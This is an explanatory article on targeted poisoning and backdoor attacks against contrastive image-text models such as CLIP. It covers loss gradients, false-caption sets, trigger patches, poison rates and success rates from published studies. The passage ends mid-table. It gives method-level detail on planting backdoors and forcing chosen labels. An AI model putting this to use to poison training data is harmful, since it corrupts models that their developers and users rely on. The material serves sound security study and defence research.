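# Targeted poisoning of contrastive models: how few training examples can force a chosen label on one test input

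## How contrastive models learn and how they assign labels

In targeted poisoning, an attacker adds a few false examples to a model's training data so that the trained model gives one test input a wrong label that the attacker chose. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, added three false image-caption pairs to a training set of three million, and the resulting models gave the chosen image the chosen label in about 40% of attempts.

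The models in that experiment were versions of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP is a contrastive model, which learns by comparing examples with one another. It learns from photographs and whatever captions accompanied them on the web, whereas an ordinary image classifier learns from photographs that people have sorted into a fixed list of classes. CLIP has no list of classes until a user supplies one. These differences matter for poisoning because strangers write the training data and the attacker can't control the final labelling step.

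### Embeddings and similarity

CLIP consists of two encoders, neural networks that turn an input into a list of numbers called its embedding. One encoder takes images and the other takes text, but both produce embeddings of the same length, which makes it possible to measure how close a photograph's embedding is to a sentence's.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v it is

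$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

where the numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length one, and their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Unrelated inputs score far lower. In one of their models Carlini and Terzis found that two random photographs typically had a similarity of about 0.1.

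### The loss for images with captions

Training adjusts the encoders to reduce a single number, the loss. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. A batch of that size allows about 1.07 billion combinations of one image with one caption, and only 32,768 of them occur in the data. The loss falls when the real combinations become more similar and the rest become less so. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, write it as one formula:

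$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_j^I,z_j^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I,z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_k^I,z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I,z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}$$

Here N is the number of pairs in the batch, $z_j^I$ is the embedding of the j-th image and $z_k^T$ is that of the k-th caption. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the inner product in angle brackets is the cosine similarity. The logarithm is natural. The temperature τ is a positive number, and the smaller it is, the more small differences in similarity count. CLIP learns τ along with its other parameters, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues stopped it from falling below 0.01 to keep training stable.

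Each fraction in the first sum is the probability that the model assigns to image j's own caption among the N captions in the batch. Each fraction in the second sum is the probability that it assigns to caption j's own image among the N images.

A batch of three pairs is small enough to work through by hand. The similarities below are invented, and τ is 0.1.

| | "a dog on a lawn" | "a basketball on a court" | "a boat in a harbour" |
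|---|---|---|---|
| Dog image | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Basketball image | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Boat image | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Take the dog image. Dividing its row by τ gives 3, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00. The probability of the right caption is therefore 20.09/23.80 = 0.84, and its negative logarithm is 0.17. The same steps give 0.24 for the basketball image and 1.41 for the boat image, which is currently closer to the basketball caption than to its own. Going down the columns, the three captions contribute 0.17, 0.41 and 0.86. The six terms add up to 3.26, and dividing by 2N = 6 gives a loss of 0.54. (A model that could not tell the pairs apart at all would score log 3, or 1.10.)

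About 70% of that loss comes from the boat pair. If training raised the similarity between the boat image and its caption from 0.1 to 0.3 and changed nothing else, the loss would drop to 0.25. The formula doesn't depend on whether a caption is accurate, so the same increase in similarity would reduce the loss by the same amount if the third caption were false.

### The loss for images alone

Contrastive learning also works without text. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, an image-only model that makes its own matching pairs. It takes two random crops of one photograph, resizes them, distorts their colours and blurs them at random. The second altered crop takes the place of the caption. For a matching pair of views i and j the loss is

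$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of view i, and k runs over every other view in the batch. N photographs yield 2N views, so each view has one partner and 2(N − 1) views to stay away from. At the largest batch size that Chen and colleagues used, 8,192 photographs, that makes 16,382. MoCo, another image-only model, has a loss of nearly the same form but compares each view with a stored queue of embeddings from recent batches.

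The method presumes that two crops of one photograph show the same kind of thing, a presumption that attacks on image-only models exploit.

Chen and colleagues also wrote out the gradient of this loss, which gives the direction and strength with which each training step moves an embedding. The pull towards the matching embedding is proportional to one minus the probability in the fraction, so it is weak for a pair that already fits and strong for one that fits badly. The image-to-caption half of the CLIP loss has the same form. In the worked example, the pull is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 for the dog image and 0.76 for the boat image.

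### From an embedding to a label

A trained encoder outputs only embeddings. Assigning a label requires a classifier on top of the encoder, and the poisoning experiments use two standard methods of building one.

The first is zero-shot classification, so called because it needs no labelled images of the new classes. The user writes a description of each class, and Radford and colleagues found "A photo of a {label}." to be a good default. The text encoder embeds the descriptions, the image encoder embeds the image, and the label is the class whose description has the highest cosine similarity to the image. If a photograph scores 0.27 against "A photo of a dog.", 0.22 against the same sentence for a cat and 0.18 for a basketball, the label is "dog". With τ at its minimum of 0.01, the model would give "dog" a probability of over 99%, although its score is only 0.05 higher than the cat's. An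 attacker who wants the label "basketball" therefore only needs that description to score slightly higher than the others.

Describing each class with one sentence is a little crude. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 80 differently worded descriptions of each class, which raised accuracy by 3.5 points over the single default sentence. An image whose embedding is close to one odd phrasing of "basketball" won't necessarily be closer to the basketball average than to the averages for other classes.

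The second way is a linear probe, which requires some labelled images. The user runs them through the frozen encoder and trains a simple classifier to separate the embeddings by a weighted sum of their entries. For example, if embeddings had only two entries, two dog photographs might land at (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), and two basketball photographs at (0, 1) and (0.28, 0.96). Subtracting the second entry from the first gives a positive result for both dogs and a negative result for both basketballs, so the probe can assign labels by sign. If a poisoned encoder places a new dog photograph at (0.6, 0.8), the result is −0.2 and the probe labels the photograph "basketball", even though every label in the probe's training data was right.

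Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes to fine-tuning, in which the user continues training the encoder, because fine-tuning can compensate for an encoder's faults and hide them. It could mask the effects of poisoning in the same way. A probe uses the poisoned encoder's embeddings unchanged, so an attack's success rate measured with a probe may not hold for a user who fine-tunes the encoder.

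Carlini and Terzis regard this separation between learning embeddings and assigning labels as the main reason contrastive models are harder to poison than ordinary classifiers. An attacker can teach an ordinary classifier the wrong class directly by mislabelling a training picture. With a contrastive model, the attacker can only try to shift the picture's embedding, and whether that shift changes the label depends on descriptions or labelled images that someone else chooses later.

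### Why nobody checks the data

Captions are attractive as training data because they already exist. Radford and colleagues point out that careful hand-labelled collections of captioned photographs held around 100,000 training images each, whereas they could gather 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021) describes ALIGN, a model of the same kind as CLIP that learned from over a billion pairs.

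One person checking CLIP's 400 million pairs at five seconds each would need roughly 280 working years, so automatic filters do the cleaning. The filtering was fairly strict for Conceptual Captions, the three-million-pair dataset in which Carlini and Terzis planted their false captions. Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, started from over 5 billion images on about a billion English web pages. Their software removed images of the wrong size or format, ungrammatical captions, and pairs in which no word of the caption matched anything an image classifier had detected in the picture. It kept 3,318,333 pairs for training. Human raters checked a sample of about 4,000 captions from the separate test portion, and a majority of raters judged 90.3% of them good. The training portion stayed as the software had left it. Sharma and Soricut (2018), in a blog post also titled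 *Conceptual Captions*, presented the absence of human annotators as an advantage because it lets the dataset grow.

A filter that compares captions with image content might well catch some crude false pairs. Carlini and Terzis did not test this, because they added their false pairs to the finished dataset. They argue that common cleaning steps are designed to remove obvious noise and were never meant as a security measure. Automatic cleaning misses a lot at this scale, even of what it targets. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited CommonPool, a scraped collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and estimated that its face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million images of real faces.

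### What the attacker can do, and how studies count success

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to assign a chosen wrong label to one target image and behave normally on everything else. The attacker can add a small number of examples to the training data, but cannot change the training process or control how others use the encoder afterwards.

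Studies differ more on what the attacker knows. Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) attack image-only models in *PoisonedEncoder*. They assume an attacker who has some pictures of the chosen class but does not know the rest of the training data, the encoder's architecture or the loss. Yang and colleagues, who propose a defence, assume the attacker knows the architecture, the training algorithm and its settings. Both assumptions are appropriate because they make the researchers' own task harder, though the false captions that Yang and colleagues test do not seem to draw on the attacker's extra knowledge.

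An attack's size can be measured by its poison count, which is the number of poisoned examples, or by its poison rate, which is that number as a share of the training set. Three poisoned pairs in a training set of three million give a poison count of 3 and a poison rate of 0.0001%. At the same rate, a dataset of CLIP's size would contain 400 poisoned pairs, so even a tiny rate can mean a fair amount of work for the attacker.

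The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the target image receives the chosen label, but studies count attempts differently. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and reported the fraction that gave the target image the chosen label. Yang and colleagues estimated that repeating this would take 3,200 hours of GPU time, so they instead trained a single model on data that contained poisoned pairs for 16 different target images and reported the fraction of those images that received the chosen label. Each image therefore changes their success rate by 6.25 percentage points, and any peculiarity of that single training run could affect all 16 outcomes.

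## Targeted poisoning, backdoors and indiscriminate poisoning

Attackers who can add examples to a training set might have quite different goals. We can distinguish these partly by whether the attacker decides in advance which input the model will get wrong, and whether they decide which wrong label it will give.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses both the input and the label the model should give it. Liu and colleagues give the example of making a traffic-sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses only the label, and the model learns to give that label to any input that carries a trigger, such as a small checkerboard patch. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker chooses neither and only wants the model to make more mistakes.

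| Aim | Input chosen in advance? | Label chosen in advance? | Attacker's task at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | Yes, one particular image | Yes | None |
| Backdoor | No, any input with the trigger | Usually | Get the trigger into the input |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | No | No | None |

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides poisoning attacks into the same three groups, but defines a targeted attack a little more loosely, as one that makes a model misclassify a specific test input. An attack would meet that definition whether the model labelled the stop sign a speed limit sign or a no-entry sign. Carlini and Terzis counted an attack as a success only if the model gave the label the attacker had chosen, which was one of ImageNet's 999 wrong labels for that input.

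*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, a 2022 survey, classes backdoors and targeted poisoning together as violations of a model's integrity, because in both cases the model still behaves correctly on ordinary inputs. The survey calls backdoors the more ambitious of the two. A user who checks accuracy on ordinary images may notice indiscriminate poisoning, but is unlikely to notice a backdoor or a targeted attack. None of the models that Carlini and Terzis poisoned or backdoored had a statistically significant drop in zero-shot accuracy.

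### Confusing terms

The word "targeted" can refer to the input or to the label. One could call a backdoor untargeted because it singles out no particular input, but most backdoors have a target label, and some authors call them targeted for that reason. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), for example, describes its subject as "targeted backdoor attacks".

*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) applies the terms "targeted" and "untargeted" to backdoors in image-only models. The targeted attack makes a classifier output a chosen label, such as "Rottweiler", whenever a patch appears in the picture. The untargeted attack also uses a patch but has no chosen label. Saha and colleagues pasted the patch onto a random 5% of the training images, across all categories, and the resulting classifiers were about 42% accurate on patched test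 images, compared with 47% for a clean model. Untargeted backdoors like this are much rarer in this literature than targeted ones.

"Poisoning" is also used inconsistently. A backdoor planted through training data is a form of data poisoning, but Carlini and Terzis and *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) use "poisoning" for the attack on a single image and "backdoor" for the attack with a trigger. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) lists PoisonedEncoder among backdoor attacks, even though Liu and colleagues designed it to work on clean test images with no trigger. The safest way to classify an experiment is to check whether the researchers altered the test images.

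### The two poisoned sets

Write x′ for the target image, b for the trigger, and C for a set of captions that fit the chosen label. Carlini and Terzis build the poisoned set for targeted poisoning as

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{targeted}}=\{(x',c): c\in C\}$$

and the one for a backdoor as

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{backdoor}}=\{(x_i\oplus b,\,c): x_i\in X_{\text{subset}},\ c\in C\}.$$

Here the $x_i$ are ordinary images from some subset of the data, and $x_i\oplus b$ is $x_i$ with the trigger pasted on. Suppose the chosen label is "basketball" and there are three poisoned pairs. In targeted poisoning, all three contain the same photograph of a dog, each with a different caption about basketball. In a backdoor attack, the pairs might contain photographs of a dog, a boat and a kitchen, each with the same trigger patch and a caption about basketball.

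In a targeted attack, the attacker must choose the dog photograph before training but has nothing to do afterwards. The model gives that photograph the wrong label whenever someone submits it. A backdoor does not require choosing the test image in advance, but someone has to add the patch to it, either by editing the file or by placing the pattern in front of the camera. Using a physical pattern is less reliable. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that its backdoor succeeded 99.99% of the time with a digitally added trigger and 65.03% of the time in physical tests.

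The attack in *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* is one borderline case. Its trigger is a concept that some images already contain, so the attacker doesn't have to alter anything at test time. It is still a backdoor by the two questions above, because the label is fixed and the set of affected images is open. But it requires a much stronger attacker, who controls the whole training process.

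### The backdoor experiments on CLIP

Carlini and Terzis placed a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard patch on 224 × 224 pixel images, covering about 0.5% of the area. In their main experiment, the patch was always in the upper left corner of both the poisoned and the test images. They could plant several targeted attacks in one model but only one backdoor, so they trained 32 new models for each of three poison rates, or 96 in total, at roughly 100 GPU-hours per model.

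The backdoor reached a 50% success rate under zero-shot classification with 300 poisoned pairs among the three million in Conceptual Captions (0.01%). Carlini and Terzis write that they followed the protocol of the targeted experiment, which counted each model as one success or failure. Their main text doesn't explain how they combined a model's answers on many triggered images into one result, so it is less clear what the 50% measures. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, list a success rate above 90% for this attack, but 50% is the only backdoor success rate that Carlini and Terzis state in their discussion of the results.

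The original gives the three poison rates as 0.0005%, 0.01% and 0.05%, but the lowest was almost certainly 0.005%, because 0.0005% of three million is 15 pairs and the plot starts at 150. The difference matters here because, at 15 pairs, the smallest backdoor attack would use only five times as many poisoned pairs as the three-pair targeted attack.

Even so, 0.01% is low. Carlini and Terzis compare it with earlier backdoors in ordinary classifiers, which needed about 1% of the training data. Those were clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example keeps a label that looks correct, while the CLIP attack uses false captions. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* points out that tampering with text is much like tampering with labels, and easier than poisoning a model through images alone. The false captions may therefore account for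 some of the hundredfold gap.

The success of a backdoor also depends on how the user assigns labels. In the targeted experiments, Carlini and Terzis found that a linear probe was vulnerable exactly when zero-shot classification was. With backdoors, they found that the probe could resist an attack that fooled zero-shot classification, and they left the reason for future work. Liang and colleagues later reported a plain patch backdoor that succeeded 97% of the time under zero-shot classification but 0.19% of the time with a probe trained on ImageNet, possibly because the false captions draw triggered images towards the text "banana" (the label in that experiment) without bringing them close to photographs of bananas, and a probe learns only from photographs.

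### Measuring a backdoor without counting labels

Since each success rate cost 32 models, Carlini and Terzis switched to a steadier measure for their more detailed tests, the backdoor z-score. It expresses how much more alike two images look to the encoder when both carry the trigger:

$$z=\frac{\bar s_{\text{trigger}}-\bar s_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}$$

The two averages in the numerator are the mean cosine similarity between pairs of triggered images and between pairs of ordinary images, and $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ is the standard deviation among the ordinary pairs. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the average was 0.78 for triggered pairs and 0.1 for ordinary pairs.

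The printed definition divides by the variance instead of its square root, the standard deviation, which looks like a second slip. Carlini and Terzis describe the gap of 0.68 as five standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 and a variance of about 0.018. Dividing by the variance would give a z-score near 37, but the scores they report are all below 6. The results make sense if the formula is missing a square root.

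Eight models per setting were enough with this measure. Carlini and Terzis justify it by showing that the more similar two embeddings are, the more likely the two images are to share a label. But the formula doesn't include the chosen label. A high z-score means that the embeddings of triggered images cluster together, and we have to assume that the cluster corresponds to "basketball". The following results are best read as measuring how well the encoder learned to detect the patch.

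Whether a fixed or randomly placed patch worked better depended on the number of poisoned pairs. Carlini and Terzis trained 80 models, half on poisoned images with the patch in a fixed corner and half with it in random places. They expected the fixed patch to be easier to learn, and with 75 poisoned pairs it was, with a z-score of 2.5 compared with almost zero for the randomly placed patch. Above about 300 pairs, adding more did little for the fixed patch, and the randomly placed patch produced a stronger backdoor that worked wherever the patch appeared in the test image.

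With 75 poisoned pairs, a 2 × 2 pixel patch failed, a 4 × 4 patch began to work, and a 16 × 16 patch did significantly better. Even larger patches brought no clear gain, and the effect may have declined at 32 × 32.

### Why a backdoor needs more examples

The targeted attack needed three poisoned pairs to succeed 40% of the time, and the backdoor needed 300 to succeed 50% of the time. The backdoor probably needed a hundred times as many because a model can memorise one image but has to learn a trigger as a general rule.

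In targeted poisoning, the test image is also the training image. Every poisoned pair pulls its embedding towards captions about basketball, so the attack succeeds if the encoder memorises the link between that one image and those captions. A backdoor has to work on images that were not in the training data. If the encoder only memorised the 300 triggered images, it would fit the poisoned pairs perfectly, but the backdoor would fail on new images. The encoder has to associate the captions with the patch and not with the rest of the image. In a few poisoned images, the patch is one of many features that could go with the captions, but it is almost the only feature that several hundred varied images share.

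*ToxicTextCLIP* applies the same reasoning to a text backdoor, in which a trigger phrase makes the model retrieve images of a chosen class. The poisoned texts come from many other classes, so that the model learns to associate the chosen class with the trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a backdoor as a shortcut between trigger and output. Saha and colleagues suggest that a patch makes an easy shortcut because it looks nearly the same every time.

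The placement results fit this explanation quite well. "A patch in the corner means basketball" is a simpler rule than "a patch anywhere means basketball", and from 75 examples the model partly learned the first and didn't learn the second at all. But that experiment was not designed to separate memorising from rule-learning. A direct test would keep the captions and the number of pairs constant and vary only how many different images carry the patch. Carlini and Terzis report no such test.

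The factor of a hundred is also rough. It compares one point from each experiment, and the two experiments may have used different captions. For backdoors, Carlini and Terzis took captions only from the training data, so that they could assume the attacker knew little. For targeted poisoning, they also considered copying the sentences that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification, which should help the attacker. The number of pairs a backdoor needs also depends on how strong the effect must be, since 75 pairs were already enough to make triggered images noticeably alike.

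### Indiscriminate poisoning needs far more

An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to change how a model treats ordinary inputs, and the clean data contain plenty of evidence about those. Lu and colleagues studied an attacker who poisons the labelled images used to train a linear probe on a clean encoder. The encoder was a SimCLR model, and the labelled images were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker knew the training data, the model and the training procedure.

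One of their attacks, Gradient Canceling, first picks a set of bad parameters ŵ for the probe and then makes poisoned images that hold the probe there. It looks for images that satisfy

$$\nabla\ell(\text{clean data};\hat w)+\nabla\ell(\text{poisoned data};\hat w)=0,$$

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the probe's loss. Training follows the gradient, so it stops at ŵ if the two terms cancel. This shows why a small poison rate is such a handicap. With three poisoned images for every hundred clean ones, the average poisoned gradient must be about 33 times as large as the average clean one to balance it.

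At a poison rate of 3%, or 1,500 images, the attack lowered accuracy from 89.71% to 60.17%. But the poisoned images looked like noise and had pixel values about 100 times larger than normal. A basic check of the data would have caught them. When Lu and colleagues required the images to stay close to real photographs, accuracy fell only to 87.21%. A two-step method lowered accuracy to 75.34% by first computing harmful embeddings and then searching for natural-looking images that produce them.

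A rate of 3% is 300 times that of the CLIP backdoor and 30,000 times that of the three-pair attack. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the smaller attacks, because they used a much larger dataset and poisoned a different stage of training. The 3% rate amounts to 1,500 images, no more than Carlini and Terzis used in their largest backdoor experiment. But those images caused a moderate loss of accuracy, while three pairs were often enough to control the label of a chosen image.

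### Backdoors in 2026

Researchers have since made backdoors in CLIP much more reliable, at least under favourable conditions. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained CLIP model on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, of which 1,500 were poisoned with the label "banana". Their trigger resembles a QR code, and they optimise it so that the model embeds triggered images close to real images of the chosen class. The attack succeeded 99.99% of the time under zero-shot classification on ImageNet, while accuracy on clean images fell from 59.69% to 58.92%. With a linear probe on ImageNet, it still succeeded 87.43% of the time.

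The 99.99% result is not directly comparable with the 50% from the 2021 experiment, because the poison rate was thirty times higher, at 0.3%, and the model was fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch. The plain patch reached 97% in the same set-up, so the new method added only about three percentage points to the zero-shot result. Its advantage is mainly with linear probes and after attempts to remove the backdoor.

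Liang and colleagues also assume a powerful attacker, who may control the training process as well as the data, though they test versions that poison only the data. Their abstract states that the attack's success rate stays above 99.90% under nineteen defences, with a loss of clean accuracy below 0.8%. Their own results show that this claim is too strong. After CleanerCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes the model on clean data, the backdoor survived with a success rate of 96.32%, and clean accuracy was 53.22%, against 56.01% for an unpoisoned model that had gone through the same procedure.

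*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) defends against poisoning by trying to find the poisoned pairs in the training data. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) offers a defence for users who receive a trained encoder and can't inspect its parameters. *GARD* (2026) compares methods for repairing a backdoored model across six attacks. It defines the attack success rate as the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label, excluding images that already belong to that class. A targeted attack would not affect this measure, because its test image carries no trigger, so a repaired model could score close to zero and still give the target image the wrong label.

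## How a few false captions change the label of one image

Training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption more similar, whether or not the caption is true. If a dog photograph has captions about basketball, each pass through the data moves its embedding a little closer to the text encoder's embeddings of sentences about basketball. If it moves far enough, the nearest class description at test time is "A photo of a basketball." and the model gives the chosen label.

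Carlini and Terzis call the attack straightforward and claim no new technique for it. We still need to explain why training moves the image's embedding rather than the captions' embeddings, and how three captions can outweigh what the encoder has learned from thousands of real dog photographs.

### The caption set

The caption set is the collection of false captions that the attacker pairs with the target image, and its size is the poison count.

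Carlini and Terzis assembled caption sets in two ways. The first was to take every caption in the training data that contained the name of the chosen class. This method is rough, since a search for "basketball" also returned a caption about a hoop on the side of a house, but it worked because most of the captions fit the class. The second was to copy the 80 sentences that CLIP's zero-shot classifier uses to describe each class, such as "a toy basketball". This assumes the attacker knows how the user will assign labels.

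The second method should have a geometric advantage. The classifier compares an image's embedding with the average of the embeddings of those 80 sentences, so pulling the image's embedding towards all of them moves it towards that average. Captions from the web are more scattered, and some will pull it slightly away from that average.

The target images came from the validation set of Conceptual Captions, which the models did not otherwise train on, so each target image appeared in training only with false captions.

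### The pull on one image

The gradient of the loss shows what a single training step does to the target image. Let z be its embedding, $t_1,\dots,t_N$ the embeddings of the captions in the batch and $t_j$ the image's own caption, which in this case is false. Leaving out the constant 1/2N, the image-to-text part of the loss for this image is

$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot t_j/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(z\cdot t_k/\tau)}=-\frac{z\cdot t_j}{\tau}+\log\sum_k\exp(z\cdot t_k/\tau).$$

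Differentiating the first term with respect to z gives $-t_j/\tau$. Differentiating the second gives every caption's embedding divided by τ and weighted by $p_k$, the probability that the model assigns to that caption. Together they make

$$\nabla_z\ell=-\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(t_j-\sum_k p_k t_k\Big).$$

Training moves against the gradient. The sum still includes the image's own caption, and taking it out gives the direction of movement in a more readable form:

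$$-\nabla_z\ell=\frac{1-p_j}{\tau}\Big(t_j-\sum_{k\neq j}\frac{p_k}{1-p_j}\,t_k\Big).$$

The first term in the brackets pulls the image towards its own caption, and the second pushes it away from a weighted average of the other captions in the batch. The weights are largest for the captions that the image already resembles. For a dog photograph with a basketball caption, those are mostly captions about dogs, so the second term tends to push the image away from its true class.

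A false caption starts with a probability near zero, so the factor $1-p_j$ is close to one and the pull is almost as strong as it can be. The pull also depends on the temperature τ. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) gives τ as 0.01 at the end of CLIP's pre-training, so 1/τ rises from about 14 at the start to 100.

The formula leaves out two complications. First, CLIP rescales every embedding to length one, so only the part of the gradient that changes the embedding's direction has any effect. Second, training moves embeddings indirectly, by changing encoder parameters that all images share. A step that turns the dog photograph's embedding therefore also disturbs the embeddings of other images, and later clean batches may partly undo the turn.

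### An example in two dimensions

If embeddings had only two entries, each would be a point on a circle, described by a single angle. The similarity of two embeddings would be the cosine of the angle between them. If the dog photograph started at 0°, with "A photo of a dog." at 10° and "A photo of a basketball." at 80°, its label would change when it passed 45°, halfway between the two descriptions.

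The attacker adds three pairs with captions at 65°, 80° and 95°. Each pair is in a separate batch with a genuine dog caption at 10° and a boat caption at −60°. In this example, τ is 0.1, the captions stay fixed, and the photograph turns one degree per unit of gradient. All these numbers are invented.

In the first batch, the photograph has a similarity of 0.42 to its false caption, 0.98 to the dog caption and 0.50 to the boat caption, giving probabilities of 0.4%, 98.9% and 0.8%. Each caption's turning effect is the sine of its angle from the photograph, which is 0.906 for the false caption. The average effect of the three captions, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.168. Subtracting this from 0.906 gives 0.738, and dividing by τ gives 7.38, so the photograph turns by about 7.4°.

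The dog caption slows this first step slightly, because it lies between the photograph and the false caption. Once the photograph has passed 10°, the same push drives it forward. Repeating the calculation for three passes gives these results:

| Passes completed | Angle of dog photograph | Similarity to dog description | Similarity to basketball description | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.98 | 0.17 | dog |
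| 1 | 27.4° | 0.95 | 0.61 | dog |
| 2 | 56.4° | 0.69 | 0.92 | basketball |
| 3 | 60.8° | 0.63 | 0.94 | basketball |

The label changes during the second pass. The third pass adds only 4.4°, because the false captions now fit fairly well, so the factor $1-p_j$ has shrunk. At the start of that pass the model already gives the 65° caption a probability of 95%.

In real training, poisoned pairs appear in a far smaller share of the steps. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 passes over three million pairs, with 1,024 pairs in a batch, which comes to about 88,000 steps. Three poisoned pairs would appear in at most 90 of them. A real batch may also contain genuine captions about basketball, which would push the photograph away as it came close to them.

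### The captions could move instead

The example kept the captions fixed, but CLIP trains both encoders. The caption-to-image half of the loss produces a gradient of the same form for each caption, pulling it towards its own image and pushing it away from others. The three captions could therefore turn towards 0° while the photograph did not move. The poisoned pairs would fit just as well, but the attack would probably fail, because "A photo of a basketball." could remain near 80° and the photograph would still be closest to the dog description.

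Carlini and Terzis identify this as the main difficulty of attacking a model with two encoders. The model can fit a false pair by changing the image's embedding, the caption's embedding or a bit of both, and the loss has no built-in preference. (An attacker who would be satisfied with either a wrong image or a wrong caption doesn't have this problem.)

To address this, they pair the image with many different captions. The model can then improve the fit of every poisoned pair either by changing the image's embedding or by changing the embedding of every caption, and they argue that the first is simpler to learn. If the attacker repeated one caption many times, the model would need to change only one embedding in either case, so this argument would give no reason to expect the image's embedding to change rather than the caption's.

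There is probably a second reason, which they do not state. Captions from the training data already have genuine images, and moving one of these captions towards the dog photograph makes it match its own image less well. The text encoder also processes all sentences with the same parameters, so it can't easily move three basketball captions without disturbing others that use the same words. The target image has no true caption in the training data, so only its resemblance to other photographs of dogs holds it in place.

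A rough calculation shows how much further the image could move than the caption. It ignores the pushes and assumes that every pair pulls with equal strength, so each embedding settles where its total similarity to its partners is highest. A basketball caption with one false image at 0° and 30 genuine images at 80° settles at 78°. The dog photograph, paired only with its three false captions, settles at 80°. Adding one true caption at 10° would bring it back only to 64°, still well past the boundary. Few sentences on the web come with 30 photographs, but groups of similar sentences might behave roughly this way.

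This second reason applies less clearly to the 80 zero-shot sentences. They may not appear in the clean data, in which case only their similarity to genuine captions keeps their embeddings from moving. If the text encoder moved the embeddings of all the basketball sentences together, including the class description, the dog photograph could still receive the chosen label, but other dog photographs might receive it too.

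The best evidence that the image's embedding moves is indirect. The targeted attacks also fooled linear probes, which use only the image encoder, so a change confined to the text encoder can't explain their success. This doesn't show that varied captions caused the change, because Carlini and Terzis did not compare a varied caption set with a single repeated caption.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman also state that a diverse caption set ensures that the attack changes the image encoder, but they don't test this claim. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe both the poisoned image drifting away from other images of its class and the false captions drifting away from other captions of their class.

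### What each encoder contributes

Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, tested the two encoders separately. They fine-tuned OpenAI's trained CLIP model on poisoned data for ten passes. They measured success using image search, in which the model ranks a collection of photographs by similarity to a given sentence.

Their first attack has almost the same structure as the one by Carlini and Terzis. They paired one photograph of an aeroplane with many captions about sheep, so the aeroplane is the target image and "sheep" is in effect the chosen label. They used 125 poisoned pairs, which made up 0.08% of a training set that combined two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and PASCAL. They then searched for images using sentences about sheep that the model had not seen in training. The aeroplane photograph was among the top ten results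 for 96.8% of these sentences. Its average rank was about 2, compared with 79 for randomly chosen sentences.

The attack was harder on a larger collection. On COCO, which has over 120,000 photographs, it used 1,420 pairs to link captions about boats to one photograph of a dog. The dog photograph ranked in the top ten for 78.4% of boat sentences, with an average rank of about 13 among 3,900 test images.

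In their second attack, Yang, He and colleagues tried to link whole classes. They paired sheep captions with various aeroplane photographs and checked whether new sheep sentences would retrieve new aeroplane photographs. An aeroplane appeared in the top ten for 93.6% of them. They used this attack to compare the encoders, freezing one or both of them during fine-tuning so that only the remaining one could learn from the poisoned pairs. These are the averages of five runs on the Flickr30k and PASCAL data:

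| Encoders free to change | Aeroplane ranked first | Aeroplane in top ten | Average rank of best-placed aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20.8% | 95.8% | 2.4 |
| Image encoder only | 13.0% | 95.5% | 2.8 |
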